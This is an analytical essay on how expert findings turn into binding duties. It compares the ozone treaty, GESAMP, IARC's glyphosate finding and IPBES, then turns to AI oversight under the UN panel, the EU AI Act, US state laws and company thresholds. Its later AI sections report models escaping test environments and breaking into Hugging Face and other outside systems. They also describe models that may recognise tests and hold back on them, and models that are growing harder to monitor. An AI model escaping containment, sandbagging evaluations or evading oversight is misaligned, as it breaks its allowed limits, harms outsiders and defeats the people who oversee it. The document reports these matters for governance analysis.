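The two gases also posed different legal problems. Making new CFC-11 for foam was illegal, so China could shut down any producer it found without deciding how much pollution was acceptable. HFC-23 comes from factories that operate lawfully, and a government enforcing the duty to destroy it would have to show that a plant could practicably destroy more. Governments could replace this standard with a fixed limit on emissions, but that would probably take another amendment.

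### Where the monitoring stations are

A few remote stations are enough to measure the world total, because long-lived gases spread through the whole atmosphere. Tracing a source requires a station close enough to catch polluted air before it mixes with the rest. Measurements at Mauna Loa showed that the extra CFC-11 came partly from eastern Asia, but the station was too far away to determine how much. Stations in South Korea and Japan were close enough for researchers to estimate the amount from eastern China. A factory emitting the same amount in a region without such stations could be much harder to find.

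Scientists advising the parties have identified ten regions and locations where new monitoring stations would fill gaps, and are evaluating five of them first. The Ozone Secretariat says an online tool lets interested governments estimate what a station would cost them. For 2026 the parties allowed the secretariat to spend up to $100,000 on evaluating sites and preparing for monitoring, which is enough for planning but not for a network. TEAP included regional monitoring in its estimate of what the Multilateral Fund needed, but the parties agreed on far less than it estimated.

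In November 2026 governments acknowledged that the gaps were important but adopted no decision on closing them. They discussed who would govern and pay for the stations, how countries would share the data and who would be liable if something went wrong. The Ozone Secretariat says that the parties could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for potential host countries. These countries may also have been cautious because a station can expose emissions from factories in their own or neighbouring countries.

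These practical questions affect how independent the measurements are. If a host government could withhold data that embarrassed it, a new station might do little to expose unreported emissions. But a government that had no say over the data might refuse to host one. The parties could settle this by agreeing on a publication date for all stations' data before any station started operating.

### Conditions for an effective check

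**Someone other than the regulated party has to take measurements.** Factory reports are still necessary, because air samples can't show which valve is leaking. But a factory's figures need independent confirmation, and so do an AI developer's tests of its own models.

**The result has to reach a body with the authority to act on it.** Montzka and colleagues published their finding in a scientific journal, and no government was obliged to read it. But the finding reached the agenda of the treaty's parties within six months, because they already met every year to hear from their panels.

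**The rules have to specify what to do about a discrepancy.** The HFC-23 gap meets the other two conditions, with good measurements and annual meetings to discuss them, but the parties have not agreed on what to do when the two estimates disagree. In the CFC-11 case, much depended on China's willingness to act. The treaty is stricter about missing data. In November 2025 the parties formally found Armenia, Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe in non-compliance because they had not submitted their 2024 data. A country that submits an incomplete figure on time faces no such automatic finding.

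Governments could agree on a response before they know whom it will affect. If the gap between the two estimates exceeded their combined uncertainty for, say, three years in a row, every country with plants that might produce the gas would have to admit independent inspectors or explain by the next meeting why it would not. Because the duty would apply to all of these countries, delegates could start an investigation without naming a region. The three-year condition would reduce false alarms caused by unusual winds, but it would also give an illegal producer three years before any inspection.

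## Judging a link: how long each one took and why

Judging a link means dating the finding, the decision, the duty and the evidence of compliance, then asking what would probably have happened if the experts had never reported. Without that last question, a report can get credit for a decision that governments had already made.

| | 1989 ozone reports | GESAMP profile of a new chemical | IARC on glyphosate | IPBES Global Assessment |
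|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 25 July 1989 | Publication in GESAMP's yearly list | March 2015 | May 2019 |
| Decision | 29 June 1990: end CFCs by 2000 | 15 October 2004: the 13 rules; later, an IMO entry for each chemical | 7 July 2017: California lists it | December 2022: global framework |
| Duty in force | 7 March 1991 | 1 January 2007, before the finding | Warnings due 7 July 2018, but a court blocked them | None for particular countries; EU restoration law in August 2024 |
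| Lag | 11 + 8 = 19 months | None | 28 + 12 = 40 months planned; never enforced | 43 months to the framework, 63 to the EU law |
| Evidence of compliance | Consumption reports, air samples | Cargo record books, port inspections | None, as there is no enforceable warning duty | Fewer than a quarter of parties updated their strategies on time |
| Probable outcome without the assessment | CFC phase-out around 2000, perhaps with fewer other chemicals | No shipping after a provisional agreement expires | No listing | A framework anyway, with somewhat different contents |

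A new chemical has no lag between the assessment and a binding rule, because shipping it without an assessment is already banned when GESAMP publishes the profile. If the experts are slow, the company loses sales, whereas more chlorine reached the atmosphere when governments were slow to act on the ozone reports.

The IPBES figure makes the negotiations look slower than they were, because it includes about two years of pandemic delay. Without that delay, governments would have adopted the framework roughly 19 months after the assessment. Governments acted on the ozone reports in London after 11 months, so the difference in speed was fairly modest. The larger difference is that the London decision bound every party, while the framework gave individual countries hardly any new duties.

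The last row of the table is the least certain. IARC's influence is the easiest to establish, since California's own scientists had seen no reason to list glyphosate. In the IPBES case, governments were due to agree on new biodiversity targets in 2020 anyway, so the Global Assessment can be credited with only some of their content.

The 1989 ozone reports probably deserve less credit than their dates suggest. In March 1989, four months before the draft synthesis, the European Community decided to ban the treaty's five CFCs by 2000. A day later President Bush promised that the United States would phase out CFCs by the same year, "provided that safe substitutes are available", according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. The reports therefore cannot have persuaded either of them to accept a phase-out in principle. They may have helped turn the promises into a binding timetable,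 since the technology panel met Bush's condition by finding substitutes for nearly every use. They also gave delegates the evidence for controlling methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride.

### Where to start the clock

The lag for the London controls can be anything from 16 months to 17 years, depending on what counts as the finding.

| Starting point | Date | Time until the London controls took effect |
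|---|---|---|
| First scientific work linking CFCs to ozone loss | 1974 | about 17 years |
| Report of NASA's Ozone Trends Panel | 15 March 1988 | 36 months |
| Draft synthesis by the treaty's panels | 25 July 1989 | 19 months |
| Final synthesis | November 1989 | 16 months |

The longest figure is the time the world took to act on a warning, including years when the evidence was weak and there was no treaty. The 19-month figure is the time the treaty's parties took to turn their own experts' report into a rule, so it is a better measure of the procedure. Counting from the final synthesis makes the procedure look slightly faster than it was, because delegates had been working with the draft since the summer.

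The 1988 report organised by NASA is harder to dismiss because it raised serious doubts about whether the 1987 controls were strong enough. A critic could argue that governments knew enough by then and spent 16 months waiting for their own panels to confirm it. But the report did not assess substitutes use by use, and many CFC users still maintained that the 1987 controls were a reasonable compromise.

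How long the GESAMP link took depends on whether we count the roughly 26 months governments needed to bring the 13 rules into force, which they had to do only once.

The measured time also depends on the end date chosen. The London controls took effect in March 1991, but the 50% cut they required was not due until 1995. A fair comparison should measure from when a body with the power to act receives the finding in a usable form to when the duty enters into force. Anyone who publishes that figure should also give the longer ones.

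### Why some assessments influence decisions

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how research reaches decision-makers in four fields: American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that users must find information credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. Credible information meets scientific standards. Relevant information (they call it "salient") bears on a choice the user faces. For example, a farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rain will start as well as how much will fall. Information is legitimate if the people who produced it considered different interests and treated them fairly.

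A report that falls short on one of these qualities can fail even if it does well on the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, completed before IPBES existed, was meant mainly for the parties to the biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it because the assessors had asked questions that didn't interest them. Improving one quality can also damage another. Keeping officials away from the experts protects credibility, but it stops the officials from telling the experts what officials need to know.

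Cash and colleagues argue that each quality has a threshold, but they don't try to specify it. This makes the theory hard to test, because after an assessment has failed, a researcher can usually find some audience that thought it irrelevant or unfair. The journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) claims only that efforts with all three qualities are "more likely to be effective", which is easier to defend.

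The three qualities do more to explain why an assessment gets officials' attention than to explain its legal effect. IPBES scores well on all three, but its findings seldom lead to legal duties. By contrast, IARC's finding put glyphosate on California's list without the state's own scientists having to agree.

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, introduce nine case studies by different researchers. Two concern international negotiations, four concern national policy and three concern local decisions, such as whether farmers in Zimbabwe used rainfall forecasts. The team started with the cases and looked for patterns. They first defined influence as getting governments and others to do something they would not otherwise have done, but found this too narrow because an assessment may first change people's goals or their understanding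 of a problem and affect policy only years later.

The team also concluded that the process of making an assessment matters more than the report. Scientists, officials and other participants learn from one another while they work on the assessment. An engineer on the ozone technology panel, for example, could have heard about a new solvent at a meeting and tried it months before the panel published anything. Measuring the lag from publication leaves out this earlier influence.

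Some of the nine cases suggest that factors other than the assessment were the main reason for a change. In central and eastern Europe, assessments of acid rain became more influential largely because the political situation changed. Global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. A procedure that works well in one place may therefore work poorly in another, even if the experts carry it out the same way.

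Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, focuses on the people involved. He conducted more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, and used files from UNEP and the US State Department. He argues that an "epistemic community", in this case a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded policymakers, affected the timing and strictness of CFC controls. Its members informed governments and manufacturers and helped them develop their policies. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, which changed the situation for other governments and companies. Such a network can work without any formal link. But governments cannot create one just by writing it into a treaty, and its influence may fade as its members retire.

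In *Discerning Experts*, Oppenheimer et al. (2019) used interviews and historical research to study how experts reach their judgements before they publish an assessment, and what can bias them. They examined assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. In an article about the book on Common Dreams (2019), they write that scientists have underestimated the threat of climate change, although sceptics often claim they have exaggerated it.

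The lag doesn't show how long caution delayed a finding. If experts wait two more years for better evidence and governments then act in 19 months, the lag is still 19 months, although people have been exposed to the harm for two more years. Waiting can be justified, as it was when scientists had to rule out unusual winds before blaming new CFC-11 production. But publishing late can make the next link look faster than it would if experts had published early and governments had taken time to be convinced.

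### Was ozone an easy problem?

The ozone problem was probably easier than most, and if almost any procedure would have worked, the short lag is much less impressive. Falkner reports that 13 CFC producers from around the world set up joint programmes in late 1987 and early 1988 to test substitutes. These companies could afford to give up CFCs. In 1987, CFCs made up 2% of DuPont's revenue and had below-average profit margins. They made up about 0.5% of turnover at Hoechst, the largest German producer. DuPont had spent some $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s and committed another $75 million or more in 1988 and 1989. If governments banned CFCs, the companies with the best substitutes could sell them to customers who could no longer buy the cheaper product.

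The timing also supports Falkner's view that business led. DuPont endorsed a complete phase-out in March 1988, 16 months before the treaty's panels produced their draft synthesis. Hoechst followed in December, and in April 1989 it set 1995 as its target. Falkner writes that the technology panel merely "confirmed what industry insiders had known for some time". Companies controlled the research, so their choices largely determined which cuts governments thought possible.

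Parson gives the assessment a more active role. He thinks the technology panel was supposed to report how large a cut was feasible, but its engineers made larger cuts feasible by working together.

The two accounts conflict most clearly over who made the phase-out possible. DuPont decided within about two weeks of the NASA report, and its managers credited the growing scientific evidence. Haas also credits scientists with influencing the company. Falkner replies that the NASA report was not conclusive and did not recommend any particular policy, so DuPont could have kept defending the 1987 controls, as most CFC users did. Both explanations can be partly right, because DuPont's finances explain why it could afford to support a phase-out but not why it announced its support so soon after the report. Under either explanation, DuPont acted before the treaty's own panels had reported.

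The electronics industry gives more support to Parson, though not conclusively. Manufacturers had long argued that CFC-113 was essential for cleaning circuit boards, and the US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents. In 1988 AT&T and Petroferm announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients could replace it. World consumption of CFC-113 then fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. The first alternative came from companies, as Falkner would expect, but the panel's meetings gave other companies a way to learn about it and test the claims, which fits Parson's account. We can't tell from the consumption figures how much of the decline to attribute to the companies' work and how much to the panel's meetings.

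Methyl chloroform is better evidence that the panel had an effect of its own. Its producers lobbied against controls at the London meeting and lost. The technology panel had concluded that industry could eliminate 90–95% of its use of ozone-depleting solvents by 2000, which made it hard to argue that controls were impractical. But electronics firms were already replacing these solvents, which also weakened the producers' case.

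The same chemicals were much harder to replace in other uses. In refrigeration and air conditioning, use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. American carmakers planned to start introducing CFC-free air conditioning in 1994, the year DuPont intended to stop making CFCs. Because 140 million cars still needed CFCs for repairs, the US government asked DuPont to continue production for another year. Manufacturers also won long phase-out periods for HCFCs. In 1995 TEAP judged that ending HCFC use by 2015 was technically feasible but too expensive, because equipment would last well beyond that date.

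Methyl bromide was harder still to phase out. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, describe how the farm industry delayed the phase-out with the support of Australia, Canada and the United States. They consider this resistance a threat to the treaty's scientific basis, but say governments eventually overcame such delays. Andersen helped lead TEAP, so he and his co-authors had little reason to exaggerate the treaty's failures.

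All these chemicals came under the same treaty, panels and voting rules, so the procedure cannot explain why some disappeared much faster than others. Commercial interests and the availability of substitutes clearly mattered a lot. But the adjustment and the amendment adopted in London in the same week took effect 17 months apart, which those factors cannot explain. Interests largely determined what governments would agree to, and the procedure determined how soon the agreement became law and which countries it bound.

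The ozone problem also looks easier now than it did at the time. Chemical companies resisted controls for more than ten years, and in 1987 neither producers nor users accepted that a phase-out was feasible. Even so, biodiversity loss is a harder problem, since no company can invent a substitute for farmland. The difference between the London controls and the Kunming-Montreal framework therefore cannot all be due to the links.

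### Should a finding require a response?

Velasco and colleagues want to keep assessment separate from regulation to protect experts from political pressure. They describe an international assessment of agriculture, to which more than 400 experts contributed from 2005 to 2008, as an example of how governments can reject a report that takes sides on policy. The assessment advocated agroecology, a way of farming that relies more on natural processes, and criticised industrial agriculture. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final version. However, economic interests were also involved, and these governments might have objected to a more neutral report as well.

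The opposing argument is that a finding is wasted if nobody has to respond to it. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* held a milder version of this view. They thought the IPCC should offer guidance on desirable and feasible responses as well as present the facts. All the interviewees said they took part mainly for the chance to influence policy. They are unpaid, so a panel whose reports never influence policy could eventually have trouble recruiting such experts.

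IPBES provides the clearest support for requiring a response, because its members can approve an assessment and then ignore it without explanation. The repeated requests for more analysis of the HFC-23 gap also support requiring one.

The glyphosate case shows the danger of going too far. IARC had stayed out of regulation, as Velasco and colleagues recommend, but it could not stop California from using IARC's classifications as automatic triggers for regulation. That gave Monsanto a strong reason to attack the working group.

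GESAMP's experience suggests that an automatic trigger need not compromise the experts. Its scores depend less on judgement than IARC's classifications do. A company that wants to ship a new chemical also needs GESAMP's assessment, while Monsanto was already selling glyphosate and had nothing to gain from IARC's. Either difference could explain why the two triggers had such different results.

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to satisfying both sides. Its experts can be independent even though its governments must review the controls, because the two requirements apply to different people. But the governments can finish a review without changing anything, which would not satisfy someone who wants findings to lead directly to restrictions.

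### What four cases cannot prove

The four cases differ in subject, legal setting, industry resistance and quality of evidence, as well as in their links. With so many differences and so few cases, nobody can calculate how many months a particular design choice saves. The cases can still disprove some general claims. An automatic trigger is not always faster than a vote, for example, because California's planned lag for glyphosate was twice as long as that of the London controls. But the cases cannot establish that triggers are usually slower, or that a treaty with a duty to review will usually be tightened.

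The Montreal Protocol is also an unusual treaty. Canan and colleagues note that of the thousands of international environmental agreements, about a dozen of them major and global, only the Montreal Protocol is universally praised. Studying it can show how its procedures worked, but other treaties with similar procedures may have failed without attracting much research. Glyphosate is also atypical, because it is an exceptionally valuable product.

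Larger studies have similar limits. Clark and colleagues say their nine cases were for exploring ideas rather than testing hypotheses. The National Academies' *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) compared eight assessments but left out others because there was too little information about them. An assessment that everybody ignored is less likely to leave good records, so this selection can make assessments look more influential than they are.

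A better test would follow every finding of one body, including the forgotten ones. Researchers could take all the agents IARC has placed in Groups 1 and 2A since California's law passed in 1986, and record when the state listed each one, whether a company sued and when warnings became compulsory. They could compare the results with those of a state that has no automatic rule. This would show whether the 40 months planned for glyphosate were typical, and how often automatic listing created a duty that would not otherwise have existed.

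## What AI assessments trigger today

Experts assess AI at every level, from a United Nations panel to the companies that build the models, but most of their findings go to people who have no duty to respond. The European Union is the main exception. An alert from its scientific panel obliges officials to decide within two weeks whether to act. The table shows what the main assessments had led to as of early December 2026.

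| Assessment | Made by, and how often | Access to models | Goes to | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, roughly once a year | Published research and what developers disclose | Governments at AI summits | Nothing |
| UN panel's report | 40 experts, once a year, with shorter briefs in between | Mostly what developers disclose | UN member states | Discussion at a yearly meeting |
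| EU qualified alert | Panel of 60 experts, whenever a majority agrees | Documents, if the AI Office agrees to request them | The EU's AI Office | A decision within two weeks |
| EU model evaluation | The AI Office or experts it appoints, when needed | The model itself, including source code | The European Commission | Nothing automatic, but restrictions and fines are possible |
| Company capability evaluation | The developer, usually before a release | Full | The company's management | Whatever the company's own rules provide |

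### Two international reports

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The report, written by experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the summits produce declarations instead of treaties.

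The UN's panel has a more formal position, as a standing body that the General Assembly created in 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Like IPBES, it may inform policy but not prescribe it, though it doesn't need governments to approve its text as IPBES does. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a broad consensus among the members, none of whom has to endorse every point.

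The panel released that report on 1 July 2026, and governments were due to hear the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, when they met for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Five days from publication to a meeting of governments is very fast compared with the other systems. But the dialogue is a forum for discussion, so governments can take part without accepting new obligations.

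The panel also has limited access to evidence. It reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that developers largely design the tests themselves. It also says that policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late, and that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. An annual report can't fix either problem, although the panel also plans to publish briefs on particular topics as they arise.

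UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he launched the report, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If countries took the full year, they would agree on the framework nearly 17 months after the preliminary report. The ozone treaty's parties took 11 months to go from their experts' draft to the London decision, but they already had a treaty to amend. Guterres can't impose a deadline on governments, and a framework would not necessarily bind them.

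### From an EU alert to a restriction

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives its experts a clearer route to a decision. It sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk", meaning one large enough to affect the whole EU. The European Commission's AI Office enforces both sets of rules.

A model usually enters the stricter category because of how much computing its training used. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report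 serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

This threshold is the closest thing in AI law to GESAMP's table, because a number triggers a legal duty without anyone having to decide that the model is dangerous. A developer can calculate the number before training ends, so the duty can arise before the model is finished. But the number measures the computation used to train a model, not its capabilities, so a developer that learns to train more efficiently could build an equally capable model below the threshold. The Commission can therefore also designate other models, using criteria such as the size of the training data and the number of registered users.

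A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Its most formal tool is the qualified alert. The steps below come from the European Commission's *Article 90*, which reproduces the law, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out the procedure:

1. Members of the panel decide to prepare an alert. They need reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the conditions for the stricter category.
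2. If they need a developer's documents, the member in charge of the task (the rapporteur) can ask the AI Office to obtain them. At least a third of the panel must support the request. The AI Office has two weeks to process it and can refuse.
3. A majority of the panel votes to issue the alert, which takes 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons.
4. The AI Office evaluates the alert and decides, within two weeks of receiving the complete version, whether to use its powers. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
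5. If it goes ahead, it informs the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or ask for corrective measures, with three panel members advising it.

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, evaluators can examine the model through an API or ask for its source code. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer explains its own tests and safeguards.

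The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers commitments during a dialogue with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

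An alert can also lead to designation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), if the panel shows that a model below the computing threshold is as capable as models above it, the Commission can place it in the stricter category, which requires the developer to assess risks and report incidents. An expert finding could therefore lead to lasting duties for a developer even if the Commission never asked it to change the model.

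The procedure resembles the Montreal Protocol's, since officials must consider the experts' findings but may leave things as they are. The two-week deadline is far shorter than any in the Protocol, but it covers only the decision to open a case. The procedure sets no time limit for completing an evaluation or requesting a measure, so a binding duty could still come long after the experts' finding. The AI Office can also ask for more information before it decides, and the two weeks don't start until the alert is complete.

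Some details make alerts less likely. The Commission pays experts for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for preparing an alert on their own initiative. It is also unclear whether experts preparing such an alert can get documents from a developer, because only an officially appointed rapporteur may ask for them. The AI Office has to give the panel reasons for refusing a request for documents, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require reasons for closing an alert. A majority of the panel could therefore warn of a serious risk and not be told why no action followed.

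### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission appointed the expert panel on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

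By then there had already been incidents to investigate. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

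According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Brussels news site Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post.

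The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models in the stricter category also received questions about their additional duties.

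According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, people's ability to monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. Its members then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

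None of this required a qualified alert, because the European Commission can request information on its own initiative. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's contribution without mentioning an alert, and no alert has become public. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation requires its opinions and recommendations to be published, subject to exceptions for confidential information, but doesn't mention alerts in that requirement.

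*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. More than four months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, the AI Act had led to questions and replies but no known corrective measure. An alert would probably not have made much difference, since the AI Office was already looking into the incidents. It would matter more for a risk that officials had overlooked or preferred not to pursue.

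The Commission may also face a legal challenge over whether the AI Act covers these incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the law applies to models that escape during testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. Each side can cite part of the Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

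If the narrow reading prevails, the EU will have strong powers over a model once it is on sale but much weaker ones before then. That would be a serious gap, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory can harm outsiders even if it has never been on sale. The wider reading, however, could bring ordinary research under a law that was meant to exempt it.

Staffing limits what the Commission can check itself. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the safety unit at more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Commission has also hired outside specialists, including the evaluation group METR, to help spot signs that models are evading human oversight.

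Uuk describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to have the Commission follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computing they use. The trigger at 10^25 operations works only if someone can check the computing use that developers declare.

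### American duties to publish and report

American states have focused on making developers disclose what they know. The table compares their main requirements with those of a voluntary federal accord.

| Measure | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
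| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

A safety framework describes how a company will identify and manage severe risks from its most advanced models. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

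These laws require disclosure more than they restrict models. Developers have to report incidents to the state. California also requires them to publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model, and to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This gives California information about unreleased models that the EU may lack if the narrow reading of its law prevails. But no official has to respond to the summaries, and developers don't need the state's approval to release a model.

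The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Under California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a risk more likely. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might meet none of these criteria, in which case its developer could comply with the 15-day rule without reporting the break-in.

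Publishing a framework has an indirect legal effect in California, where a large developer that breaks its own framework faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can hold a developer to a promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk without particular safeguards. But the developer decides what to promise, so a vague framework exposes it to less legal risk than a precise one.

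The White House accord has earlier deadlines but no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to it. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring auditors and 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before the standards they might be expected to apply. That gives them time to learn how each company works, but companies will choose their auditors before knowing how demanding the job will be.

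Illinois and the White House both rely on audits, which can show whether a company follows its own procedures. Neither the Illinois audit requirement nor the accord's hiring deadline requires a company to withhold a model if the auditor finds a problem. Of the measures in force in December 2026, the EU's Article 93 gives a public authority the clearest power to take an advanced model off the market because of its risk.

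### Company thresholds and OpenAI's pause

Inside a company, an assessment can stop work almost immediately. Companies usually set capability thresholds in advance and decide which safeguards each one requires. Staff then test the model's capabilities, for example whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the result reaches the threshold, the company must add the safeguards before it goes further. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needed them during development as well.

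This works much like a GESAMP score, except that the company writes the table, runs the test and decides what counts as a sufficient safeguard. The UN panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own thresholds. But it notes that there is no standard way to evaluate the models and no outside check on the results.

The tests can also misjudge what a model can do. A model may score too high because it saw the answers in its training data. Scoring too low is more dangerous, because the score could stay below the threshold and the safeguards would never apply. Unlike a chemical in a laboratory, some models appear to recognise when they are being tested, and the panel warns that a model could hold back on a test of dangerous abilities, either because someone instructed it to or by its own choice.

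OpenAI's latest pause, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, followed an incident rather than a test score. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026).

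OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what changed after the September pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Developers support these decisions with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

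The review before staff use is probably the most important change. A threshold that applies only at release does not address harm that a model causes during development, as the summer's incidents showed. Under the new stages, the people responsible must make a decision before the model gains wider access to the company's systems.

The pause lasted 11 days, less time than the AI Office has to consider an alert. OpenAI could act quickly because the people who learned of the problem worked for the organisation that could stop the training. That arrangement also let OpenAI decide when the problem was solved. It is hard to tell whether 11 days was long enough, since no outside body had to agree before training resumed. The pause delayed the company in a competitive market, which suggests that it took the incident seriously, but a company under more financial pressure might have paused for less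 time.

The Commission could not easily have ordered the same pause. Article 93 lets it restrict a model's availability on the market, whereas OpenAI stopped training and evaluation. The Commission might try to stop training by requesting measures to reduce systemic risk, but it would first need an evaluation, and it could face the dispute over research that the AI Act's text does not settle.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

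In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported findings to the US government without going through any of these procedures. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government before the public. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not name the algorithms or disclose the companies' methods. It said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

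Officials had acted by then. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The two companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027.

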